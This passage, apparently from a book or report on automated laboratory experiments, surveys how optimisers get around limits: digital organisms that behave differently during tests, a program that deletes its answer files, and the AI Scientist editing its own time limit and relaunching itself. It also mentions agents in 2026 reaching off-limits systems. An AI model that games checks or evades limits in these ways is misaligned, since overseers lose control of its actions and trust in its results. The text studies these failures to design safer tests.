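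The best-known evidence of optimizers getting around limits comes from digital evolution, in which software repeatedly copies and varies candidate designs and keeps the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, several of which involve limits much like those on automatic experiments.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His software had a gate that tested each mutant in an isolated environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test's unchanging inputs and not reproduce during it. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so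 some still passed. He solved the problem by monitoring reproduction in the real environment. The light detector in the trapped-ion simulator always counts zero photons, which is also an unchanging input, so a laboratory with a similar gate should monitor the actual run too.

Optimizers have also exploited flaws in simulators. In a simulation of aircraft landings, evolved control programs produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the computer recorded zero force, so the programs got perfect scores for landings that would have destroyed the aircraft. Karl Sims found that some of his simulated swimmers twitched small body parts rapidly. His simulator used a simple method to calculate motion at each time step, and during such fast movements its errors accumulated and pushed the swimmers forward at impossible speeds.

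Budgets failed when they measured the wrong thing. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, limited processor time, and it produced programs that slept forever because sleeping uses none. A timer outside the program would have stopped them. In another test, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which every candidate received a perfect score. Making those files read-only would have prevented this.

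Deleting a command from an action vocabulary may not prevent its effect, because other commands may still produce it. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push a box around. The optimizer found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open, so the arm could pick the box up.

An optimizer working on physical hardware can exploit effects that no simulator includes. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to distinguish between two signals. It worked only at the laboratory's temperature, and it got worse when he disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit. Those parts apparently affected the rest through electromagnetic coupling. A checker that examined only the wiring would have classified them as irrelevant.

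These accounts show that a search can get around limits without intent, since digital evolution has no plans or understanding. They don't show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions, so uneventful searches are missing from the collection. The searches could also try vast numbers of candidates with little effort, and Thompson's took 5,000 generations. A robot that runs 30 experiments a day has far fewer chances to come across a flaw. But if the selector first searches a million protocols in the simulator and sends only the best to the robot, selection can favor protocols that exploit the simulator's flaws, as it can in digital evolution.

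Correcting the setup often worked, although sometimes only after several attempts. GenProg's users changed the score or forbade certain behaviour, and eventually got programs that were really fixed. But in a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the first results put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, the next results violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

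### From the AI Scientist to the Toronto agent

An early example with a language model is the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and its academic partners built in 2024. It proposed research ideas in machine learning, wrote and ran the code, and drafted papers. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, its code kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. Its developers recommended strict sandboxing.

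The episode is easy to over-interpret, because programmers often raise the limit when they see a time-out error, and a model trained on their work may suggest the same thing without treating the limit as a safety measure. Whatever the explanation, a laboratory can't rely on a limit in a file that the program can edit. The system is also old for the field, and today's models are much more capable. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached external computer systems that were meant to be off limits.

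The Toronto agent is a counterexample. It was refused 12 times and responded by waiting, resubmitting or asking the researcher, without trying to evade any check. Only the budget limit changed, because a person wanted more measurements, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent pressed for the change. In the later replays, the agent never reported a condition as the best unless it had measured it, even with budgets of one or two injections, where a lucky guess would have counted as a success.

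Twelve refusals are still a small sample. Even if they were independent, the true rate of evasion could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The refusals also gave the agent little reason to look for a way around them, because a full queue empties by itself and there is no benefit to queuing the same well twice. Liu and colleagues designed the system so that the agent couldn't reach the instrument directly, so the result reflects the architecture as well as the agent's behaviour.

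A better test would use harmless materials and a limit that prevents the system from getting a higher score. The leaf-dye laboratory could make sure that strong salt solution would improve the result, then leave it off the reagent list but still allow long heating in an open vessel, which can produce it indirectly. It could then compare 100 protocols from the selector with 100 random ones from the same permitted set. If 30 of the selector's protocols ended with strong salt and only two of the random ones did, the search would be getting around the limit, whatever reasons the system gave for heating the vessel.
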